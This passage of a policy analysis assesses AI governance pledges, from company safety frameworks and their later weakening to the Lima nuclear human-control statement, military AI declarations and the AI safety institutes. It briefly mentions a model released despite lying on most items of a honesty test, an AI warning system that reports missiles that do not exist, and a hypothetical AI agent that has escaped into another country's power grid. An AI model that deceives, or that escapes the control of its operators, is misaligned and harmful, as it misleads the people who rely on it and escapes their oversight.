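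### Changes and breaches since 2025

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working. xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. The researchers found no clear justification for such changes, though the Seoul text required companies to publish their reasons.

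Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases in which companies appear to have broken or avoided their own rules. xAI's finished framework barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI released its first model with a "High" rating for cyber abilities without all the safeguards the rating seemed to require. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Two outside analysts thought the wording was clear, but no independent body exists to settle such disputes.

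Anthropic's policy had been the strictest in the industry, but in February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A slowdown would have been very expensive while competitors continued. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that the deepest promises are the hardest to keep. Anthropic kept its Seoul promise to give reasons by publishing long explanations for the change, but it weakened its promise not to develop dangerous models.

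The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers complained that the companies were "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These are four of the six companies that met the hardest Seoul promise in December 2025. If each company's score drops to 0 and nothing else has changed, the overall score for that promise falls from 42.5% to 32.5%. If each drops to −1, it falls to 22.5%. Grades for pledges should therefore be dated, since a company can keep a promise one year and abandon it the next.

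The table shows the grades side by side. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades cover only safety frameworks and come from a panel of seven experts who graded nine companies.

| Signatory | Detailed policy before Seoul | Score for publishing | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | +1 | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | +1 | 33% | C+ |
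| G42 | No | +1 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | No | +1 | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | +1 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | No | +1 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | No | +1 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | No | +1 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | No | +1 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | No | +1 | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | No | +1 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | No | +1 | 8% | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | No | 0 | Not graded | Not graded |
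| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | No | −1 | Not graded | D− |
| Mistral AI | No | −1 | Not graded | F |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | −1 | Not graded | Not graded |

The Institute also graded two companies that never signed in Seoul. Alibaba got a D−, the same as Z.ai, and DeepSeek got an F, the same as Mistral. Signing seems to have made little difference for Z.ai and Mistral, the two signatories. More than two years after Seoul, the Institute was still urging both of them to publish a full framework.

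Companies are still making new promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. All six had already signed the Seoul text. The new plan centres on independent audits, which would go beyond Seoul's "if at all", and the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). It will be easy to check whether each company has named an auditor and whether the auditor has reported. The ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed in Britain, are only days old. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as principles for "responsible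 development", and anyone judging them would have to split them into specific actions before scoring them.

### The White House pledges of 2023

Summit pledges can usefully be compared with the eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, cybersecurity and labelling AI-made content. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

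The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some probably protect their weights well but haven't said so publicly, and the researchers gave no credit without public evidence. Others barely develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them.

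OpenAI's scores of 83% from Wang and colleagues and 33% from Stelling and colleagues are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues looked for any public evidence that a company had done what it promised, while Stelling and colleagues compared companies' plans with those in the nuclear industry. Anyone who quotes either score should also give the standard behind it.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they did to keep each promise and which of those actions they would not have taken without it. The White House pledges had no such requirement. The Seoul pledge came closer because it called for a public document by a set date.

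### Whether Seoul caused the frameworks

The summit almost certainly did not prompt three of the companies to write their safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies before it, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Any restraint these three have shown since then is weak evidence that the summit worked.

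The case that the Seoul pledges had an effect is much stronger for the other companies. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that companies had announced over half of the frameworks that year. METR's count had reached 12 by March. If both counts cover the same 12 companies, at least seven announced their frameworks in the first three months of 2025, close to the Paris deadline. The count then stayed at 12 until December. Companies that acted only for commercial reasons would probably have spread their announcements more evenly.

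Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the talks gives a rough estimate of the summit's effect. Ten of the original 16 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025. Three would have done so without the Seoul summit, and others might have followed because customers and investors were asking about safety. Since more frameworks are better, the subtractions in Helm and Sprinz's score are reversed here. If only three companies would have published without the summit, the score is (10 − 3) ÷ (16 − 3), or about 0.54. If eight would have, it is (10 − 8) ÷ (16 − 8), or 0.25. Eight is a guess, but the summit helped in either case.

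Law explains more of what has happened since. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Neither was in force in March 2025, although companies already knew the European rules were coming. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. If a company still has a framework in 2027, anyone assessing the Seoul pledges should check whether the law now requires it before crediting the pledges.

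The summit may also have influenced the law. Velasco and colleagues write that the EU code built on the summit commitments. Gallagher says that lawmakers in California and New York wrote their laws around the companies' existing frameworks because no other approach could pass. But even without the Seoul summit, lawmakers could have copied the three older policies. Legal duties also don't guarantee stricter promises. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a second, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed policy voluntary.

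### The governments' own pledges

Governments also made promises in Seoul, and the most important was about thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set the levels of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

The Toronto method gives two results for this pledge, depending on whether the judge uses the ministers' cautious statement or the bolder opening of the British press release. The manual excludes general statements of aspiration, so the ministers' "ambition" might not count as a commitment, but the press release's "agreeing" would. Under the press release's wording, all 27 countries and the EU would get −1, or 0%, because Paris produced no thresholds, unless somebody finds joint proposals elsewhere. A government could therefore avoid a bad grade by citing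 the ministers' statement, even after benefiting from the publicity for the press release.

Companies had promised to align their own thresholds with relevant international agreements, but governments produced no agreement on thresholds for them to follow. Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks leave the acceptable level of risk implicit, so outsiders can only infer it from how a company responds. Bengio and colleagues added in 2026 that companies define their thresholds differently and test at different intervals.

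The same ministers kept their promise to support the International AI Safety Report, which had a chair and a team of writers to deliver it. Nobody in particular was responsible for the thresholds, which may be why the ministers did not keep their promise about them.

A pledge made at Bletchley also went largely unmet at first. Four leading developers had agreed to let Britain's new AI safety institute examine their models before release. In April 2024, nearly six months later, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

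Later summits produced less that could be graded. The companies' Seoul commitments were due in Paris, but the governments' statement there did not review them. Its signatories only "welcomed" the energy observatory, a verb that the Toronto manual does not count as a commitment. The New Delhi Declaration used "recognise" for its tool-sharing platform. The manual treats that verb as weakly binding, but the declaration does not pair it with any measurable action on AI risk. New Delhi therefore added no threshold or new deadline for the Seoul companies.

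### Do summits drive action?

Velasco and colleagues argue that regular summits keep governments and companies accountable, because each meeting can set work to be done by the next. They say the early summits strengthened the safety teams inside AI companies and led to "concrete commitments and progress". Their main example is the Seoul pledge, which was due by the Paris summit.

The paper was written before the Paris summit, when nobody could know whether the companies would keep their pledges. Most of the achievements it lists were texts, such as the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments. The claim about safety teams is plausible, and people close to the summits may have seen it happen, but outsiders can't easily check it.

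Critics doubt that the texts changed much. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from the time of the summit, called the pledge almost the best anyone could hope for, but said people paid little attention to whether companies followed such documents. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the retreat from pause pledges had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Two of the seven reviewers, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng, also co-wrote the optimistic paper by Velasco and colleagues, though the two assessments were made 18 months apart.

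The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as action. If publishing a framework counts, Velasco and colleagues are right, because several companies without a detailed policy produced one around the summit's deadline. This puts the Seoul pledge at level 3 for those companies. If action means giving up something valuable, there is much less evidence of it. Companies did restrict some of their strongest models in 2026, which meets that definition, but Anthropic, the clearest case, had its policy before Seoul. Level 4 would require a company that wrote its first framework because of Seoul and later delayed or cancelled a profitable model because of that framework. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious companies to watch.

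## Judging changes in doctrine, law and institutions

Talks can also lead a government to change its military doctrine, laws or budget, or to set up new offices. Such changes matter more than a line in a communiqué because they can outlast the officials who attended the meeting. But it is easy to credit talks with changes they didn't cause, because large governments publish policy documents all year and something relevant will appear soon after almost any summit.

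The basic method is to compare dated documents of the same kind from before and after the talks, such as two successive nuclear policy reviews or two annual budgets. Comparing a speech after the summit with an older regulation exaggerates the change, because speeches are nearly always warmer. Documents also differ in how firmly they bind people. A readout binds nobody inside the government, officers can be punished for ignoring a directive, and a statute stays in force until the legislature changes it. Budgets and procurement rules are often the best evidence, since a ministry that wants a human approval step in a weapon has to order one from the supplier and pay for it.

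The baseline should include drafts as well as published rules. If a defence ministry circulates a draft rule on testing AI weapons in March, endorses a declaration in June and issues the rule in September, the declaration did not cause the rule, though it may have helped officials to finish it.

### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Both governments published the sentence in nearly identical words, though the presidents did not sign a joint document. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) lists it among the "common understandings". This puts the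 statement at level 1.

The two sides' accounts matched less closely on other subjects. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints the two main readouts. Both contain the nuclear sentence, but only the American one includes the presidents' agreement to address the risks of AI systems and to be careful with military AI. China put those points in the ministry's longer overview, and its main readout contains the nuclear promise and little else about AI risk.

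The American position was not new. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements from seven of the nuclear-armed states, so readers can compare the wording by date.

| Date | Who | Document | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Defence AI strategy | Nuclear weapons, through political leaders |
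| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| September 2024 | States at the Seoul REAIM summit, including the United States but not China | Blueprint for Action | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons |
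| November 2024 | United States and China | Lima readouts | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | United States | Annual defence act | The execution of the president's decisions |
| November 2025 | China | White paper on arms control | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| May 2026 | United States | National report to the NPT review | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |

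The Lima sentence covers less than the earlier American texts. Suppose an AI system analyzes satellite data and reports to a president that 20 missiles are on their way, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the president orders a strike, a human has made the decision, so the Lima promise has been kept even if the missiles never existed. The 2022 American wording also requires human involvement in the actions that inform the decision. It does not rule out AI in warning systems, but it requires a person between the system and the president.

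#### What American law and doctrine repeat

The annual US defence act became law on 23 December 2024, five weeks after Lima, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D* (2024). The act's clause on nuclear weapons, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, declares a policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The clause contains no penalty, reporting duty or budget.

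The clause probably wasn't a result of Lima, despite the timing. Congress spends most of a year on its annual defence act. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by the advocacy group Encode, describes how the group helped to develop the provision with the armed services committees of both chambers. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the Biden administration had also barred the use of AI to get around launch procedures, in a national security memo the month before Lima.

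Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that he had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would keep to the agreement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The policy survived the change of president. But the Trump administration's report of May 2026 closely follows the wording of the 2022 posture review, including the word "informing", which is not in the Lima sentence. The policy's survival is therefore good evidence that American doctrine is stable but weak evidence that Lima affected it.

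#### The case that it was a first for Beijing

China had called for human control of AI in general but had resisted a joint position on nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* reports that the Biden administration raised the subject before the presidents' 2023 summit at Woodside, California, but did not secure even a formal set of discussions. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise made by the United States, Britain and France, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. The following month the Washington Times (2024) reported that Kurt Campbell, then deputy secretary of state, had described China as reluctant to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal at all. In September China attended the Seoul REAIM summit but did not sign the Blueprint, which contained a nuclear clause, according to Fortune's *China refuses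 to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

Two months later, Xi accepted the sentence in Lima. When a reporter asked whether Beijing had changed its position, Sullivan answered that the two sides had no such agreement at Woodside and now had one.

Sullivan (2026) later argued in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit" with the Chinese government on security. He wrote that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, partly because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere and an agreement would expose a difference between Moscow and Beijing. Sullivan led the American side and has an interest in the result, but the record from Woodside to Seoul supports his account of Chinese reluctance.

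#### The case that it cost nothing

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each country already wanted humans in charge of nuclear weapons for its own reasons, regardless of the other's policy, and that the negotiators settled only the "timing and context" of the announcement. Sullivan's remarks in Lima partly support this argument. He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Xi had particularly little reason to do so, since the Communist Party insists on tight political control of the armed forces.

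The two cases are compatible. The talks very probably changed what China was willing to say, since it had declined similar wording in September, but they probably did not change how it controls its weapons. If the promise had a drawback, it was some friction with Russia, which is hard to see from outside and was probably small. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call the promise shallow, since both states would have done the same without it.

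China's conduct since Lima has been mixed. In November 2025 the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a white paper on arms control. Its section on military AI calls for human control of weapons systems in general but has no separate sentence on nuclear decisions. In December China abstained on a UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. But at the NPT review conference in spring 2026, proposals for human control at first had "unusually broad support", according to Sethi and Samudra (2026), and InDepthNews (2026) reported that only Russia opposed the language in earlier drafts. If that is right, China did not side with Russia on a question that had once made agreement with Washington difficult. This is the best sign so far that Lima had some lasting effect on Chinese diplomacy. The negotiators dropped the language anyway, and the conference ended without an agreed document,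 according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

Lima is also a useful baseline for judging later claims. Bessent said in 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Lima had already covered nuclear weapons, so only the part about other military decisions was new.

#### Whether anyone can check the promise

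Nobody outside the two governments can check whether they keep nuclear weapons under human control. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret, and an inspector who saw the software could still miss how officers use it in a crisis. Sullivan noted that missiles are easier to count than algorithms. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions of human control and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

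A government could allow partial checks by publishing the order that tells its commanders what AI may not do, describing how many people must act before a launch, or letting foreign officers watch an exercise in which the automated warning is wrong. None of these would prove that the government obeys its own rules in secret. But an official who had published a detailed rule would have more to explain if someone leaked evidence that the government had broken it.

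On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which urged nuclear-armed states to publish national policies that affirm human control, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The states could cast these votes without giving up the principle. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), written also for Britain and the United States, restated their "long-standing commitment" to human control and complained that the resolution said too little about the benefits of AI. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. But the resolution demanded human control over entire command, control and communications systems, which covers much more than the final decision. The nuclear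 powers seem willing to promise that a human will make that decision, but much less willing to let other states influence how machines advise that human.

### Military AI and the Political Declaration

The same method works for AI in ordinary warfare, where the United States tried to spread its own rules. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. MeriTalk's *State Dept. Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI* described the declaration as non-binding guidelines. According to the text reproduced in the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, endorsing states agree, for example, that military AI should operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

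The list of endorsers grew from 31 countries in early November 2023 to 47 by the end of the month, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. It reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department held the endorsers' first meeting. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) records that 161 people from 60 countries attended and planned three working groups, with Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States as chairs. Naming chairs makes particular countries responsible for the work, which most summit texts do not do. To reach level 2, the groups would also need a procedure and a deadline for delivering something.

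The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy lost its most specific promise while gaining endorsements. The February 2023 version asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the final version of November 2023 did not. Anyone who counted only the endorsements would have seen steady progress and missed this change.

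It matters which countries stay out of an agreement. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were not on the early list. It suggested that China and Russia may have objected more to the American authorship than to the content, and that Israel and Ukraine held back because they were already using AI in their wars. These motives are guesses, but if the one about Israel and Ukraine is right, the guidelines were least attractive to some of the armies they would have affected most.

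#### The REAIM papers and the American reversal

The REAIM summits stayed large, with nearly 100 countries at the second, but by the third neither the United States nor China endorsed the paper.

The change in the American position is easiest to date from UN votes. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to the United Nations, the Assembly adopted the second resolution by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed. That resolution did little more than set up informal exchanges in Geneva.

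In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" but welcomed discussion of military AI outside the UN. Three months later it declined to endorse the A Coruña paper, which came from a process outside the UN. The forum alone therefore does not explain the refusal, and the United States may have objected to the text.

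None of this shows that American forces changed how they use AI. An endorsement is evidence of a government's attitude to a text and its sponsors. A new president can reverse it in a day, while internal rules tend to last longer.

#### Looking for national rules

Because the Declaration asks states to take measures at home, an obvious test is whether any endorsing state adopted a rule that it would not otherwise have had. The American rules fail this test because they predate the Declaration. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and revised the directive in January 2023, three weeks before the United States launched the Declaration. The American delegation at the UN boasted of this record. American policy therefore influenced the Declaration, rather than the reverse.

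Congress has built on the same domestic rules. LawAI, a legal research group, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026. A waiver is an exception to a rule that the Pentagon already had, so the provision can be explained without a summit.

The best place to look for an effect is among smaller states that had no policy on military AI before 2023. A convincing case would be a defence ministry that endorsed the Declaration and then adopted a weapons-testing rule that copied its wording, with no earlier draft of the rule. Such cases are hard to find. Armies often keep these rules secret, so it is fairer to call the effect unknown than to call it a failure, but the Declaration and the REAIM papers stay at level 1 until a ministry publishes such a rule.

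### The AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes are a stronger result because they have staff and do work that outsiders can partly see. Brookings called their creation the "most concrete outcome" of the process that began at Bletchley. By late 2024, Brookings counted institutes in Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France.

The institutes' budgets varied widely, so they are not evidence that governments took the Bletchley list of dangers equally seriously. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had promised £100 million in April 2023. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The American institute started with up to $10 million from Congress, although the United States had most of the leading developers.

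The AI safety institutes are not regulators, as Brookings noted, so they cannot demand access to a model or stop a release. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access. The EU's AI Office is the exception among the institutes' partners because it enforces the AI Act.

Voluntary access led to some testing before release. Most developers were slow to keep their Bletchley promise to let Britain examine their models, but in late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. This brings that part of the pledge to level 3.

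The tests have also led to repairs. In 2025 American government testers found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and the company fixed them within one business day. The repair was useful but cost the company little. Level 4 would require a company to delay or give up a profitable release because of an institute's findings. A government did force a model off the market in June 2026, but it used export controls, which are much older than the summits. MacCarthy and Schonander describe how an American order restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company responded by withdrawing the public one.

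#### What the joint tests found

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to connect AI safety institutes, and their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member. Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial in which members ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. The tests covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The main lesson was that seemingly trivial differences in method could change a model's results.

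If two institutes get different scores from the same model, one government could find that the model crosses a danger line and another that it doesn't. Governments therefore have to agree on testing methods before they agree on shared thresholds, which the Seoul ministers had hoped to finish within nine months.

A second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages. The members found that both the protection and the reliability of the AI systems used to grade the answers varied with the language. A third, in 2025, tested AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises used models that developers had already released, and were meant more to improve the tests than to rate the models. On the strength of these exercises, the network is at level 3 as a research arrangement, but it has not yet shown that it can reach a shared judgment on a dangerous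 model in time to affect its release.

#### What the 2025 renamings changed

In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new centre kept the voluntary agreements with companies and the tests for cyber and biological dangers. It also took on two tasks that are more political, assessing AI systems from rival countries and defending American companies against foreign rules the administration considers burdensome.

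Anyone judging a renamed institute should compare its work as well as its name. Britain and the United States both kept testing for the most severe dangers, and the British institute arguably moved closer to the threats listed at Bletchley. The American change was larger, because a body that defends domestic companies abroad may find it harder to agree on strict common tests. The institutes' international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

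#### Which would exist without Bletchley

Britain's institute would almost certainly exist without the summit. Its taskforce had money six months before the summit, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the institute and the summit as parallel responses to the alarm that followed ChatGPT. If anything, the institute's early work helped make the summit possible.

The American case is less clear. Biden signed an executive order two days before Bletchley that gave the government's standards agency new work on AI testing, so some testing would probably have gone ahead without the summit. But the administration announced the institute at the summit, which probably influenced its timing and form. Trump repealed the order in January 2025, but the institute continued under a new name.

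South Korea's AI safety institute is more likely to have resulted from a summit, because the country's president announced the plan while co-hosting the Seoul summit. Hosting may have committed the government to something it would otherwise have done later or on a smaller scale. Canada, Japan and Singapore all have strong AI research and might have set up similar institutes once Britain and the United States had them, even without a summit.

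The summits deserve more credit for connecting the institutes in a network than for founding the largest ones. Britain and the United States would probably have worked together anyway, since they signed their own agreement in April 2024 and have cooperated closely on intelligence for decades. Kenya, which joined the network in 2024, seems much less likely to have run the same tests as Japan and France without the Seoul agreement.

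## Whether meeting has value when nothing is agreed

The scale from 0 to 4 puts a meeting at the bottom, and many diplomats would say that this undervalues their work. Officials who have met several times know who on the other side can make a decision, what that person fears and how they take bad news. Communiqués don't include this knowledge, but in a crisis it may matter more than any text the officials signed. If contact is a result, anyone who looks only for documents and arrangements will miss it.

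### The case for a habit of talking

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published it after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September without a formal agreement on AI. Building trust takes time, so a government that waits for an emergency to get to know its rival has waited too long. Regular talks might also help with unanswered hotlines, since a minister is more likely to take a call from somebody he has met.

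According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, American and Chinese officials could, even without a deal, learn enough about each other's fears about AI and responses to them that suspicion would no longer serve as an excuse for reckless speed. A Carnegie commentary on the 2023 Bletchley summit noted that many people there "were meeting for the first time" and predicted that later summits would strengthen their ties.

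Most of this testimony comes from people who take part in talks. Carnegie staff had worked with the British government on parts of the Bletchley summit. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts that Kelly went to China to discuss loss of control over AI about two weeks before the May 2026 presidential meeting. Participants can see benefits that outsiders can't, but few who have spent years in a dialogue conclude that it was a waste of time.

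### How arms control ideas reached Moscow

Nuclear history provides better evidence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. It rested on the non-obvious idea that if one side can shoot down most incoming missiles, the other will build more of them, and each side will have more reason to strike first in a crisis. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) describes how a network of American scientists, economists and strategists developed this idea, how the American government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and how it then spread to the Soviet Union.

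Unofficial meetings were one route by which American arguments against missile defence reached the Soviet Union. The Dartmouth group of Americans and Soviets first met in 1960, and the Doty group met for ten years from 1965. In early 1964, at one of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both blocs, two American scientists gave a paper arguing that missile defence would speed up the arms race. The Soviet leadership was slow to accept this. When Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, made the argument to Premier Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin defended missile defence as a way of saving lives. Five years later, his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. An assessment of the Pugwash meeting in 1965 would have missed any influence it had on that treaty.

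That is a serious problem for the scale, though Adler's account doesn't show that contact alone is enough. He stressed ideas Americans had worked out at home, and he distinguished his study from those that credit international networks of experts. The visitors to Pugwash had a developed theory to pass on, which their government later backed. Experts on AI have no equally settled theory, so they may have less to pass on when they meet.

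Adler also listed other Soviet motives. Soviet leaders believed that the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted to secure their own position as equals, and hoped to save money. Soviet strategists could also read the theory in published work. A special issue of the journal *Daedalus* on arms control appeared in 1960, and a 20,000-copy printing of the enlarged edition sold out. One witness told Congress in 1969 that "all nations collect each other's basic and applied scientific output". Without the meetings, the theory would probably have reached Moscow anyway, perhaps later and with nobody there to answer questions about it.

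### What meetings can cost

Talks can do harm, because a government that doesn't want to regulate its companies can say it is waiting for an international agreement. Britain's plan to put the Manchester Compact ahead of a domestic AI law leaves room for this excuse.

Talks also make governments look concerned about safety, whatever they do afterwards. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes the Paris and New Delhi summits as moving away from governance and safety towards promoting national AI champions. If that is right, the host gains a reputation for taking safety seriously from an event that mainly promotes industry.

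If one side values the talks more than the other, the reluctant side can demand concessions for attending. Thorbecke warned that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips" and wanted to keep the talks separate from the economic contest. She also cited a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology.

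Talks also take up officials' time. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the G7 summit in France and the first UN Dialogue in Geneva fell within about six weeks. Earlier in the year, the military AI conference in A Coruña and the New Delhi summit were two weeks apart. If each of the 163 national delegations in Geneva had five members who each spent eight working days on preparation, travel and the event (both numbers are guesses), they used 6,520 working days, or about 30 years of one official's time. A large ministry can easily spare its share, but a small country may have only one or two officials who understand AI, and they could have spent those days on the country's own rules.

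Csernatoni's *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024), published by Carnegie's European centre, is the best-known version of this complaint. Its subtitle asks whether governments can get from "summit pageantry" to progress, and it calls for enforceable commitments in place of symbolic gestures. Enforceability is probably too strict a test, because nobody could enforce the Washington-Moscow hotline agreement, yet leaders used the line when it mattered. The complaint applies better to the largest events, where it is hard for participants to form a habit of talking to each other. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reported that Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the New Delhi conference and expo. It predicted little progress on governance there and described smaller and regional gatherings as more promising.

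At least some of Carnegie's researchers are open to official talks. Before the Beijing meeting in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said the Trump administration was right to put AI on the agenda, but accepted that earlier official dialogue had earned "appropriate skepticism".

### When talk carries information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argued that whether to believe such a statement depends on what the speaker wants the listener to do. They rejected both common views, that communication generally leads people to good outcomes and that nobody should ever believe cheap talk.

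Suppose an AI agent from country A turns up in the control network of country B's power grid, and A calls B. B believes the escape was accidental and needs to know whether the agent is still active. Each cell in the table below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| What A knows | B keeps the grid connected | B disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| The agent is still active | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

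Their interests match only partly, since A gets just 2 when it has to admit that it has lost control. But A never gains by lying, because both want B to stay connected if the agent has stopped and to disconnect if it hasn't. If B thinks the two cases are equally likely, its expected payoff is 1.5 without the call, whichever option it picks, and 3 with it.

Now suppose B wants to know whether A sent the agent to spy.

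| What A knows | B keeps the grid connected | B disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent escaped by accident | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| A sent it to spy | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

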